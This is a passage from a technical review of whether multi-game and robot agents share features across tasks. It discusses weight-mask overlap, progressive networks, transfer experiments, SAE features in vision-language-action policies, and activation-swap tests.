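Ansari and colleagues conclude that the common part learns something general while the separate outputs learn what is specific to each game, but the network's design produces much of this contrast by itself. The common layer computes ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), so the sensitivity of unit *i* to input *j* is *W*ᵢⱼ when the unit is active and zero otherwise. Averaged over many states, it is *f*ᵢ*W*ᵢⱼ, where *f*ᵢ is the fraction of states in which the unit is active. Both games use the same *W*, so their average Jacobians can differ only in how often each unit is active.

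Comparing the output Jacobians, by contrast, means comparing two sets of weights that the network learned separately. If the output layers are linear, the Jacobians are those weights. The Jacobians could differ even between games with the same rooms, and comparing the two games that have the same rooms would measure that difference.

The small difference in the common layer is therefore evidence that units fire about equally often in both games, which is the weakest test for a shared feature. Even this conclusion depends on the size of a typical entry, since a difference of 23 is small if most entries are near 200 but large if most are near 30.

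With 50 common units, performance on the game with the different arrangement began to fall after about 400 training steps, then recovered. With 100 units, it improved faster and more steadily. Ansari and colleagues suspect that updates for the two similar games interfered with learning the third, and that the wider layer gave the network enough capacity to avoid this. The network eventually reached the best possible score on all three games, even with 50 units.

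### Finding the weights that a task needs

Activations are the values that pass through a network, and weights determine how the network computes them. A weight mask is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and deletes the rest. Csordás and colleagues developed a way to learn such a mask for each task in a trained network.

1. Train the agent on all its games, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight *w*ᵢ an adjustable number *l*ᵢ, and keep the weight with probability σ(*l*ᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ)). Set this probability to 0.9 at the start.
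3. Draw a mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities, multiply the weights by it, and run the masked network on driving frames only.
4. Adjust the *l*ᵢ to reduce the driving error plus a penalty for keeping weights. Because a jump from zero to one has no useful gradient, the method uses the smooth probability when it calculates the adjustment.
5. After many repetitions, keep every weight whose probability exceeds 0.5 and delete the others.

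Repeating this for the maze gives a second mask. The usual measure of overlap is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. A researcher can also delete every weight the driving mask kept and check whether the agent can still solve the maze.

If the penalty is too weak, the masks keep weights that the task does not need, and the tasks appear to share more weights than they do. Csordás and colleagues recommend training a mask on all the tasks together and raising the penalty until performance starts to drop, then lowering it slightly. They also warn that networks too small to learn their tasks well tend to share more weights.

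To check that the method gives stable results, two masks were trained for the same task in an image classifier. They overlapped by 93.26 percent on average. In another check, a network was edited so that two additions had to use the same hidden layers, and the method correctly found almost complete sharing.

A mask identifies one set of weights that is sufficient for a task, but other sets may also be sufficient. In the network that added two pairs of numbers, Csordás and colleagues deleted the hidden weights in the mask for one pair but left the input and output layers intact. The network still added that pair with about 90 percent accuracy, so the remaining weights must have been able to compute most of the sums. Two tasks can therefore have different masks even though the network could perform both with the same weights.

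### Common weights in an underwater navigator

*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) applied weight masks to two agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on several tasks. One agent collected objects of a given colour in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, with separate tasks for red, blue, purple and grey. The other steered a simulated underwater vehicle in HoloOcean towards a given species, such as a crab, a shell or an octopus. Both agents received the target as a one-hot label.

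Liu and colleagues trained each mask to reproduce the original network's estimates of future reward on one task while keeping as few weights as possible. Of the weights that at least one mask kept, 96.84 percent in MiniGrid and 98.23 percent in HoloOcean were in every mask. Another 1.58 and 1.45 percent, respectively, were specific to a task, and 81.25 and 85.46 percent of those came from the label inputs.

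Masks that keep most weights must overlap a good deal even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose there are *k* masks, and each keeps any given weight with probability *p*, independently of the others. A weight is in all of them with probability *p*ᵏ and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The expected share of common weights is therefore

*p*ᵏ / (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

For four masks that each keep 90 percent of the weights, this is 0.6561/0.9999, or about 66 percent.

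Liu and colleagues do not state *p*, but they report that pruning removed 12.82 percent of the weights in MiniGrid and 33.37 percent in HoloOcean. If these are averages per mask, *p* is about 0.87 in MiniGrid and 0.67 in HoloOcean. They do not give the number of HoloOcean tasks, so the table assumes three.

| Agent | Weights kept, *p* | Tasks, *k* | Overlap expected by chance | Reported overlap |
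|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 0.87 | 4 | 58% | 96.84% |
| HoloOcean | 0.67 | 3 (assumed) | 31% | 98.23% |

The percentages might instead count only weights that every mask removed. For MiniGrid, (1 − *p*)⁴ would then be 0.1282, so *p* would be about 0.40 and the overlap expected by chance would be about 3 percent. The reported overlap is far above chance under either interpretation.

Masks can easily overlap more than independent masks would, though, because some weights are so small, or lead to such inactive units, that no task needs them. Liu and colleagues found that the masks removed large parts of whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, which suggests that some units contribute little to any task. Masks for quite different tasks would also remove these weights. Better baselines would be the overlap between two masks for the same task and the overlap between masks for tasks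 with little in common. In the image classifier, two masks for the same task overlapped by 93.26 percent, less than the masks for four MiniGrid tasks did. The networks and penalties differ, but the comparison raises the possibility that the MiniGrid masks were not selective enough to separate the tasks.

The finding about the label inputs follows largely from the one-hot code. During the red task, the blue input is zero, so the weights attached to it have no effect and the penalty removes them. This may also explain why the MiniGrid masks generally worked best on their own tasks. The red mask removes the weights attached to the blue input, so the network may fail at the blue task even if all the other weights it needs are intact. Excluding the label weights, only about 0.3 percent of the retained weights in MiniGrid and 0.2 percent in HoloOcean were specific to a task.

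Such a low figure is plausible because these tasks have the same walls, movement and agent's view, and differ only in their target. A good solution to any of them would be to find the object that matches the label and go to it. The HoloOcean figure is less informative because that agent had learned a weak policy that performed about equally on every task. An agent that largely ignored its label would also produce nearly identical masks.

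Tasks may share weights but still use different features. If an agent uses one direction for unrelated purposes in two games, both masks would keep the weights that write to it and read from it, so the measured overlap would include these weights even though the features differ. To find out whether the agents use a common "target ahead" feature, Liu and colleagues would need to identify it in the activations from one task, test it in another, and remove it in both.

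### Same operation, separate weights

The near-total overlap in the navigation agents seems to conflict with the addition experiment, in which a network used separate weights for the same operation. Csordás and colleagues provide an explanation with a second experiment, in which they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, given a label for the operation. This time the operations differed but used the same input and output units.

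When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights in the addition mask, accuracy on multiplication fell from 100 to 69 percent in a feedforward network and to 6 percent in an LSTM. In the earlier experiment, deleting the weights for the first sum left accuracy on the second sum at 94 percent in the feedforward network and 100 percent in the LSTM. The two different operations therefore relied more on shared weights than the two identical ones did. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are.

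The navigation agents had common inputs, common outputs and similar tasks, so both influences favoured overlap. It is harder to tell whether they favour overlap in game agents. All Atari games use the same pixel inputs, but a ball and a truck produce different pixel patterns, and the agent may have separate outputs for each game.

Another experiment is closer to one game with different graphics. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels they had rearranged, then gave it ten more rearrangements one after another. They froze the weights that each task used and let the network learn a new first layer for each one. In principle, that layer could undo the rearrangement and pass the image to the existing later layers. The network reused less than 20 percent of its weights while it had free ones, and shared more only when these ran out. Learning tasks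 in sequence with frozen weights differs from training on all of them together. However, Chawla and colleagues' network, which learned two versions of Othello at once, also represented the same squares in nearly perpendicular directions when the symbols changed.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing, because ordinary weights change the form of the data as they move it. When they set up the digit network to favor old weights, it shared many more of them in its later layers, so this sharing was possible even though training had not produced it without that help.

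*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) reports more favourable evidence that networks divide a task into reusable parts. The networks received four images of two shapes and had to pick the one that broke a rule. In one version, the rule was that one shape must be inside the other and touching it. A network could solve this with one detector for "inside" and another for "contact", or learn the combination as a single pattern.

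To test whether the network has separate detectors for "inside" and "contact", the researchers trained a mask to detect "inside" while ignoring "contact". They tested the masked network on cases where the odd image differed only in "inside" and cases where it differed only in "contact". Then they deleted the masked weights from the original network and ran both tests again. If the detectors are separate, the masked network should do better on the "inside" cases, and the network without those weights should do better on the "contact" cases.

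Lepori and colleagues found this pattern in many image networks and in a small version of BERT trained on similar tasks with sentences, though not uniformly. When the rule combined "contact" and the number of shapes, one type of image network appeared to have a compact part for "contact", while its processing of number was more spread out.

They also repeated the search in untrained networks with random weights, because a mask can sometimes create a function by selecting weights that never performed it. Three of the results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those in random networks, but the others did. Csordás and colleagues checked for the same problem by masking only some of a network's layers. Accuracy usually dropped little, which suggests that the masked layers still performed their original function, but one large network on the double-addition task was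 an exception.

Lepori and colleagues say their results extend earlier work by Csordás and colleagues, who found that masks trained on some commands or mathematics problems often failed on others that followed the same rules. Csordás and colleagues had not searched for the individual steps involved, such as a general "repeat" operation. Lepori and colleagues searched for such steps and found some.

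Finding separate parts for "inside" and "contact" shows that a network can use different weights for different functions. Because the researchers trained a separate network for each rule, it does not show that a network would use the same "contact" weights in a second task. They could test this with the same materials by training one network on both the inside-and-contact rule and the number-and-contact rule, with a label indicating which applies. If a "contact" mask from the first rule also detected contact under the second, and deleting it harmed contact judgements under both rules but not judgements of "inside" or number, the network would have one contact detector for two tasks.

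## Transfer experiments with game-playing agents

Transfer experiments test for shared features indirectly, by measuring how well an agent does in a game outside its training. If an agent trained on the paddle and driving games then learns the maze faster than an untrained agent, its earlier training must have helped. The benefit could come from a contact detector, but it could also come from edge detectors in the first layers, knowledge of what the arrow keys do, or just weights that are easier to train than random ones.

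A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the agent may have a useful feature that the new game's outputs cannot use. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small maze where only the location of the goal changed between tasks. They trained an agent to reach one square, froze its network up to a late hidden layer, and trained a new output part to estimate values for a different goal. They could not get the old features to beat training from scratch when the output part was linear, but some of the features did when it was non-linear. A researcher who tried only the linear version would probably have concluded that the features were useful only for the old goal.

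Even when the walls and moves stayed the same, ordinary ReLU networks trained only to reach the first goal did worse on new goals than networks trained from scratch. This may be because rewarding an agent for reaching a single square does little to make it represent its distance from other squares. Adding certain prediction tasks during training fixed the problem, though mainly for goals close to the original. An activation function that keeps most units at zero helped more.

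### Columns that read from earlier games

Several of the researchers who had trained the ten-game Atari network also developed a method that shows which layers a new game reuses. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained a network on one game, froze it, and added a second network, which they call a column, for the next game. The new column receives the screen as usual and can also read the old column's activations. Layer *i* of column *k* computes

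*h*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = *f*(*W*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ *h*ᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + ∑ⱼ₍ⱼ₎₍<ₖ₎ *U*ᵢ⁽ᵏʲ⁾ *h*ᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)

where the sum runs over the earlier columns *j*, *W* holds the new column's own weights, *U* holds the weights of its connections to the earlier columns, and *f* is the ReLU function.

The source games were Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, and the targets were 12 other Atari games. A separate experiment used altered versions of Pong, with the picture flipped, enlarged, recoloured or covered in noise. Rusu and colleagues scored each agent by its average reward over all of training, as a percentage of the score for a single column trained only on the target game. The table gives the medians.

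| Agent | Pong versions | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| One column, pretrained, only the output layer retrained | 7% | 21% |
| One column, pretrained, all layers retrained | 160% | 110% |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 131% | 95% |
| Two columns, the first trained on another game | 169% | 112% |
| Three columns, the first two trained on other games | 183% | 111% |

Retraining only the output layer failed badly even between versions of Pong, where retraining every layer worked well, so a failed transfer test would again have hidden something reusable. The random column, which had learned nothing, raised the score to 131 percent on the Pong versions, so part of the benefit of a second column there comes from the additional units and connections. On the Atari games the random column gave no benefit, which makes the trained column's 112 percent better evidence that learned features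 helped, though the gain is small.

To find out which features the new column relied on, Rusu and colleagues measured how sensitive the agent's choices were to each one:

*F* = E[(∂ log π / ∂*ĥ*)²]

Here *ĥ* is a feature's activation, rescaled so that layers can be compared, and π is the probability of the chosen action. A high value means that a slight change in the feature would considerably change the agent's choices. Dividing each column's value by the total for all columns gives that column's share of the influence at that layer. A check on the Pong versions, which added noise to each layer until the score fell by half, gave largely the same results.

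A column learning horizontally flipped Pong reused both convolutional layers of the original Pong column but had to relearn most of the next layer, because the paddle and ball were in new places. A column learning enlarged Pong reused only the first layer. The original column depended on only one of the eight filters in that layer, and both new columns used the same one. This filter seems to be enough to detect the ball's motion and the paddle's position in all three games. It is therefore a good candidate for a shared functional feature, though it is very simple and the games differ only in how the picture is drawn.

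Across the 12 Atari targets, transfer was positive in eight and negative in two. Columns that used the old features and added their own did best, while those that depended completely on the old convolutional layers and learned no new visual features did worst. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may quickly lead the agent to a mediocre way of playing that it then fails to improve on. So heavy reuse does not show that the features suited the new game.

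The columns are separate networks joined by connections, so the results do not show what a single network would do when trained on all the games together. The old column's features cannot change to suit the new game, and the new column does not have to reserve any of its units for the old game. The new column could also learn its own copy of a feature that the old column already has. It would then show little sensitivity to the old column's copy, even though both columns compute the same feature.

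### Transfer between modes of one Atari game

Some Atari cartridges came with several modes, which vary the speed or type of objects, among other things. In the default mode of Freeway, the player crosses a road with a few slow cars, while other modes have heavier traffic, trucks and different speeds. These modes are more like one game than several, so an agent should be able to share features across them more easily than across separate games.

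Wang and colleagues trained separate Rainbow agents on the default modes of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, using 200 million frames of play. They then froze each agent's features and let it learn new values in another mode of its game for 10 million frames. These agents generally did better than agents trained from scratch, and in Freeway the features helped even in modes with trucks and heavy traffic.

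Freezing the features rules out the possibility that the old weights help only as a good starting point for retraining the whole network. A second control used the same network with its features frozen at their random initial values, and this network generally could not learn the new modes at all. The benefit must therefore come from what the agent learned in the default mode, not from the network's design or the newly trained output part.

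The random control is easy to beat, though. Filters that detect edges and moving objects would beat it without any feature for an imminent collision with a car. A stricter control would use frozen features learned in an unrelated Atari game. If those helped in Freeway's other modes nearly as much as features from Freeway's default mode, the benefit would come mostly from general visual features.

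These results also help explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which a complete policy trained in one mode failed when researchers ran it unchanged in another. The agents differed, so the comparison is loose, but an agent could have features that suit both modes and still attach the wrong values to them, and testing the complete policy would not reveal those features.

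### Generalist agents in unseen games

Lee and colleagues trained the Multi-Game Decision Transformer on 41 Atari games, then fine-tuned it on five held-out games, in an early test of whether wider training helps. Xu and Lee (2022), in *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, report that the agent learned new games from few demonstrations and scored consistently higher than models pretrained with other popular methods. This favours their pretraining method over the alternatives, but the scores do not show which features survived, because fine-tuning can change any feature.

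Later agents train on far more varied games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate players using 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52 percent higher than that of models trained from scratch. That is a relative figure for the best case, so it could mean a rise from 25 to 38 percent of tasks. The comparison is still one of the more useful ones because NitroGen takes no language instructions, so the gain is less likely to come from knowledge of text. But it doesn't separate the effect of the games' variety from that of the amount of video, which would require a control model trained on 40,000 hours of video from only a few games.

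Most other recent agents start from a large pretrained model, which makes the source of any transfer harder to identify. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned a Gemini model on a mix of Gemini's ordinary training data and gameplay from three research environments and seven commercial games. The agent takes screen images as input and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. The team tested it on Minecraft and on ASKA, a Viking survival game, neither of which was in its gameplay training data, and reported robust generalisation to unseen environments.

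Gemini's training data probably includes a great deal about Minecraft, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to see how far the agent could rely on that knowledge. ASKA was first released in June 2024, so Gemini's training data should include less about it. But ASKA involves gathering resources, using menus, crafting and fighting, all of which occur in the games the agent was trained on. Success in ASKA could come from features shared across games, from Gemini's general ability to interpret images and instructions, or from both.

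The first SIMA agent had a related problem. Luo and colleagues point out that its image encoders had been fine-tuned on pictures from some of the games later treated as unseen. Goat Simulator 3 was an exception, so the result for that game is better evidence of transfer.

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes agents trained on data from more than 500 games. According to *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), the smallest mixture-of-experts version had no training in ViZDoom, a test environment based on the shooter Doom, but earned an average reward of 14.54 over four of its maps. To know how much of this reward came from training on other games, a researcher would have to compare the agent with the vision-language model it was built from, which could presumably already recognise monsters and doors.

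*Game2Player* (2026) compares a model with 9 billion parameters before and after training on a collection of web games. The trained model made 53.1 percent progress on GameWorld, a benchmark of 34 browser games that shares no games or tasks with the training collection. Luo and colleagues report 30.0 percent for the untrained version. Both versions began with the same general knowledge, so the gain of about 23 points must come from the game training, though some of it could come from practice at playing browser games with a keyboard and mouse.

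Comparisons that hold the amount of data fixed are easier to find for world models, which predict what a game will do next instead of choosing actions. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) pretrained such models on up to 20 games, adapted them to five unseen games using 1,000 moves from each, and measured how often they predicted the next frame exactly. With similar amounts of pretraining data, a model trained on two recordings from each of 20 games reached 34.0 percent, and one trained on all the recordings from four games reached 29.2 percent. Training on more games therefore seems to help even when the amount of data is similar, although the experiment used only one pretraining run for each setting.

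*From Word to World* (2025) compares joint with separate training for language models that predict the next state of text environments. Both used 1,000 recorded episodes per environment. Joint training generally gave better predictions, except for an environment whose format differed from the others. But a jointly trained model sees several times as much data in total, so its advantage could simply come from more training.

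### Interface skills and knowledge of game worlds

Luo and colleagues favour the view that agents transfer mainly what they know about screens and controls, with shared parameters appearing to carry "interface competence more broadly than world-specific competence". If so, good scores on unseen games would be weak evidence about whether agents use a shared feature such as "contact is near".

The main evidence from transfer experiments comes from *Scaling in Games* (2026), in which Zhang and colleagues compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. More data improved performance in the training games. More variety improved transfer to related worlds but gave limited gains in distant ones. Training also seemed to have two phases. The agent first learned to handle the interface and improved across many worlds. Later gains were confined to the training games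 and related games.

Two other results fit this pattern, though neither isolates the interface. In a distillation study that Luo and colleagues describe, a small model learned from teachers in two or three browser games and then played two new ones. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts in one new game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the baselines. On a harder second task, it made about as much progress as the best baseline in one game (58.0 against 59.6 percent) and more in the other (39.4 against 24.3 percent). In the second result, none of the world models pretrained on up to 20 games predicted more than 3 percent of a new game's frames exactly before adapting to it, so what they had learned did not include the new game's rules.

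In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), a language model played small puzzle games while keeping written notes on their rules and on strategy. After training on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, it won 46.9 percent of Minesweeper games without further weight updates. A model trained on Minesweeper itself won 53.5 percent, and an untrained model that was told the rules won 25.8 percent. Wang, Wu and Xu conclude that the agent transferred its ability to reason and plan, not the rules of a particular game. But part of its advantage over the untrained model may come from the notes, so an untrained model that kept the same kind of notes would be a better baseline.

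Training can also improve scores just by teaching a model the expected form of an answer. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) includes a control for this. A language model trained to infer rules for transforming lists solved 40 percent of problems with unfamiliar rules, while a copy trained on the same prompts with random answers solved 6 percent. A similar control for a game agent would pair the training frames with button presses from other moments in the same game. The agent would still learn what the screens look like and which buttons exist, but not when to press them. Any remaining advantage on a new game would have to come from general vision, familiarity with the controls or easier optimisation.

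The interface reading predicts much superficial sharing. An agent that plays all its games with the arrow keys could have one feature for "about to press left" in every game, and researchers could mistake it for a shared contact detector unless they control for the button pressed. A key that opens a door in one game and eats food in another would add more false matches, because a feature for pressing it is active in both games but serves different purposes.

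An agent may transfer poorly to very different environments even if its features are shared across them. For example, a feature that detects imminent contact might work perfectly in a new game, but the agent would still score low if it had not learned whether contact wins points or ends the game.

Luo and colleagues propose tests that change one part of a game at a time, such as its appearance, controls or rules. These tests would be more informative if researchers also monitored a candidate feature, such as one thought to track contact. If swapping the left and right keys makes the feature respond at different moments, it was tracking a button. If it still rises before contact, and removing it causes collisions under both sets of controls, it probably tracks something in the game world. Running the same test in a second game would then show whether the two games share the feature.

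## Sparse features and activation swaps in robot policies

Researchers have tested individual features more directly in robot policies than in game agents. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One VLA can put soup in a basket, open a drawer and turn on a stove with the same weights, so a researcher can check whether a feature for an approaching grasp has the same function in each task.

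### Robot tasks as environments

A vision-language-action model (VLA) closely resembles a multi-environment agent if each combination of scene and task counts as an environment. The objects, layout and goal change between environments, and the policy has to determine its actions from the images and the instruction. The design does not force the policy to share features between tasks or to keep them separate.

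The tasks a VLA is trained on usually share one robot arm, the same physics and one format for movements. The command to close the gripper does the same thing in every task, whereas the "up" button does different things in the driving game and the maze. Sharing features should therefore be easier for a VLA than for a game agent, so finding shared features in a VLA is only weak evidence that a game agent would have them.

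Researchers also usually fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each benchmark. Swann and colleagues studied two copies of the VLA π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the other on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms in many places. They found a feature in each copy that becomes active when the arm grasps or places an object. The two features belong to networks with different weights, so their resemblance is evidence of universality rather than of sharing within one agent. The π0.5 model before fine-tuning would be more like a multi-game agent, because it learned from more than 10,000 hours of data from several kinds of robot.

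### Features for grasping and carrying

π0.5 has a vision-language backbone, called PaliGemma, and an action expert, a smaller network that uses the backbone's activations to produce movements. Swann and colleagues also studied OpenVLA, which uses a single language model for both jobs. They trained SAEs on several layers of each model. A VLA processes hundreds of pieces of image and text (tokens) at every time step, and they averaged the activations over all of these before training the SAE. On their project page, Swann and colleagues explain that the time step is the natural unit for robot data.

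For each SAE feature, they calculated four statistics:

- Episode coverage, *c*, is the fraction of episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- Onset count, *o*, is the number of times the feature switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes in which it is active.
- Activation size, *a*, is the feature's peak value in an episode, averaged over the same episodes.
- Relative run length, *r*, is the average duration of each burst of activity as a fraction of the episode.

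A feature that responds to grasping should be active in many episodes, switch on in short bursts, and do so more often when there are more objects to pick up. Feature F1129 in layer 5 of the LIBERO model's backbone (the sixth layer, counting from 0) fits this description. It switches on when the arm first grasps an object and again when the arm puts the object down, so it has two onsets in one-object tasks and four in two-object tasks. F1902 is active between these onsets, while the arm carries the object, and becomes stronger as the arm nears the goal. F128 rises before a grasp, when the gripper is above the target. All three features are active in more than 99 percent of the LIBERO episodes.

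The DROID model has similar features despite its more varied scenes. One switches on at each transition between stages of a task, and did so 16 times in an episode where the arm moved eight bottles. Another is active when the gripper pinches something thin, such as a plate's edge or a towel, and about half as active during wider grasps.

Swann and colleagues steered two of the LIBERO features while the policy controlled a simulated robot. They tested each feature in three tasks, steering from the tenth time step until the end of the episode. With F128 added, the arm approached the object it was supposed to pick up and hovered above it without grasping. With F1902 added, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal location. In one task, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it out of the way.

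Each direction therefore had a matching effect in different tasks and scenes, which makes F128 and F1902 two of the best candidates for shared functional features in any agent of this kind. The particular behaviours matter more than a change in movement alone, because strong pushes along random SAE directions also moved the arm in a separate test. Steering does not show that the policy depends on these features in normal operation. Testing this for F128 would require removing it in several tasks and checking whether the arm lines up badly with the object in each.

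### What the memorised share measures

Most features did not look like these. To classify thousands of them, Swann and colleagues first labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand for each of the two datasets. A general feature responds to the same kind of event across diverse episodes, while a memorised one is tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict these labels from the four statistics and applied it to every feature. The table gives totals over four backbone layers of π0.5 and five layers of OpenVLA.

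| Model and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse training data produces more general features. This is plausible, but the three rows differ in more than their data. OpenVLA has a different architecture from π0.5. Its row also has a discrepancy, because the checkpoint that Swann and colleagues name was fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, while the activations come from LIBERO's Goal tasks. If both details are right, features tied to particular Goal episodes cannot come from memorizing those episodes during fine-tuning.

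The rows for LIBERO and DROID also use different classifiers. With σ as the logistic function, the estimated probability that a feature is general is

LIBERO: σ(−4.20 + 1.89*o* + 1.80*c* + 0.52*a* − 0.36*r*)

DROID: σ(−1.78 + 0.74*o* + 2.36*c* + 0.35*a* − 1.04*r*)

A feature that switches on once, briefly and weakly, in half of all episodes has *o* = 1 and *c* = 0.5. With the small terms set to zero, its probability of being general is about 0.20 on LIBERO and 0.53 on DROID, so a cutoff of 0.5 labels it memorised on LIBERO and general on DROID. There are reasons to use a different standard for each dataset, since LIBERO's tasks often share scenes and a feature tied to one scene can be active in many episodes. But some of the gap between 97.4 and 89.2 percent may come from the difference in standards. Applying each classifier to both datasets would show how much.

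The LIBERO classifier would also reject a feature that switches on once in every episode, with a probability of about 0.38. This affects real features, such as the home-position feature described earlier, which the classifier labels memorised. A DROID feature for grasping lids has the same problem. It is active for metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes, and in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid. But only a small part of the dataset involves lids, and the feature stays active through most of each episode instead of in bursts. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the number of general features for this reason.

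Thirty labels are few for a classifier that sorts thousands of features in several layers. Swann and colleagues labeled features from a single layer by hand, left out ambiguous ones, and used statistics such as coverage and onset count to assign the labels. The classifier's accuracy on held-out labels, 100 percent for LIBERO and 96.7 percent for DROID, therefore mostly shows that it can reproduce clear cases labeled partly by the same criteria.

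Some features fall between memorised and general. One DROID feature is most active when the arm grasps chess pieces in a particular office, but it is also active, more weakly, for chess boards elsewhere, so neither label fully describes it. Memorised features can also be interpretable. Swann and colleagues could interpret 95 of the 120 features they inspected in random samples, a far larger share than they classified as general.

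The percentage also depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. Swann and colleagues mostly used as many features as the layer has dimensions, which is 2,048 for the backbone of π0.5. They found that larger dictionaries were about as interpretable but had many more features that were never active. A larger dictionary might still split one grasp feature into several features for particular objects, or include rare features that the small dictionary leaves out. Either would change the share of memorised features even if the policy stayed the same.

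Counting every feature equally can also be misleading, because a feature active in every episode counts no more than one active in a single episode. In layer 5 of the LIBERO model's backbone, 32 of 2,044 features (1.6 percent) are general. The SAE keeps the 100 strongest features at each time step, so if all 32 were always among them, they would make up 32 percent of the active features. Memorised features would still be the majority, but a much smaller one. The same layer of the DROID model has 104 general features, enough to fill all 100 places, so the count alone does not show which kind the policy uses more. Weighting features by their effect on movement would be better than weighting them by how often they are active.

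A feature can be private to one environment and still be classified as general, because an environment usually contains many episodes. Suppose the invented agent has a contact detector for the paddle game that is active five times in every paddle episode and never in another game. If a third of all episodes are paddle games, both classifiers give this feature a probability above 0.9 of being general. Memorised features are tied to something narrower than an environment, so even a correct memorised share would not be the share of private features. To find private features, a researcher would have to calculate coverage separately for each environment.

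Swann and colleagues also found that average episode coverage fell and relative run length rose as fine-tuning on DROID continued. They compared these models with one trained using knowledge insulation, a method that keeps the action expert's errors from changing the backbone. The median estimated probability that a feature was general was 0.206 with knowledge insulation and between 0.179 and 0.190 without it. The difference is small, and they describe this as only weak support for using the statistics to monitor training. Both public versions of π0.5 in the table were also trained with knowledge insulation, yet most of their features still counted as memorised.

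These results come from the March 2026 version of the study, in which all the steering was in simulation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that a later conference version includes tests on a physical robot, in which SAE features steered π0.5's choice of object when the robot had no instruction.

### Swapping activations between tasks

Grant and colleagues intervened on much more than a single feature. They recorded a policy's activations while it performed a task in scene A, then ran the policy in scene B and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every time step. If the recording encoded a concept such as "pick up the cup", later layers might locate the cup in scene B, but if it encoded a fixed path, the arm would move as it had in scene A.

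They measured the outcome by comparing movements. Let **a**ᴬ and **a**ᴮ be the movements that the policy makes in tasks A and B without any injection, and **a** its movement with the injection. At each time step *t*, the difference in similarity is

Δₜ = cos(**a**ₜ, **a**ₜᴬ) − cos(**a**ₜ, **a**ₜᴮ)

A positive Δ means the movement is closer in direction to task A. The override rate excludes ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05, and is the share of the remaining cases with Δ above 0.05. A policy whose movements are unrelated to either task should score about 50 percent. The rate including ties counts every case with Δ above zero as following task A.

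| Model | Episodes | Override without ties | Override with ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | not comparable | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Ties make almost no difference for π0.5 but matter a great deal for X-VLA. In 60 percent of X-VLA's time steps, the movement was about equally close to both tasks, so the 99.8 percent figure describes a minority of its behaviour. GR00T's rate was 57.0 percent when the researchers compared the policy's outputs, but only 6.7 percent, including ties, when they compared the direction the robot's hand moved.

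The average override rates for SmolVLA and GR00T are close to the 50 percent expected by chance, but they combine quite different results. In SmolVLA, the rate was 78.6 percent for injections into the action expert and 25.6 percent for injections into the vision-language part. In GR00T, it was 85.6 percent on the Goal tasks and 33.3 percent on the long tasks. Success at task B fell almost to zero in every model, so a low override rate does not mean that the injection had no effect. The policy may have stalled or moved in some unrelated way.

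Grant and colleagues injected random directions of the same length into π0.5 to check whether disruption alone caused the effect. The override rate was 45.5 percent over 200 episodes, close to chance, so the effect depends on the content of the recording.

They also tried the injection on a physical UR10e arm, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. When they asked the robot to put a soft toy in a bowl while injecting a recording of it stacking blocks, it carried out the block task in all 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. The robot carried out the wrong task in none of 49 trials without an injection, and in one of 48 trials with random directions injected.

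Finally, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper, even when nothing was there. Without the injection, it went to the object's new position.

### A task concept or a recorded movement

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies have learned a "coordinate-bound motor program", meaning a computation that moves the arm towards fixed positions in the workspace regardless of what is there. The results for π0.5 allow a simpler explanation. The injection replaced the output of layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18 layers, for all 50 future movements that the model plans at once. After layer 17, the model only converts the activations into movements. Information about scene B therefore has almost no way to affect the result, and the arm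 would follow the recording even if earlier layers contained a fully general concept of the task.

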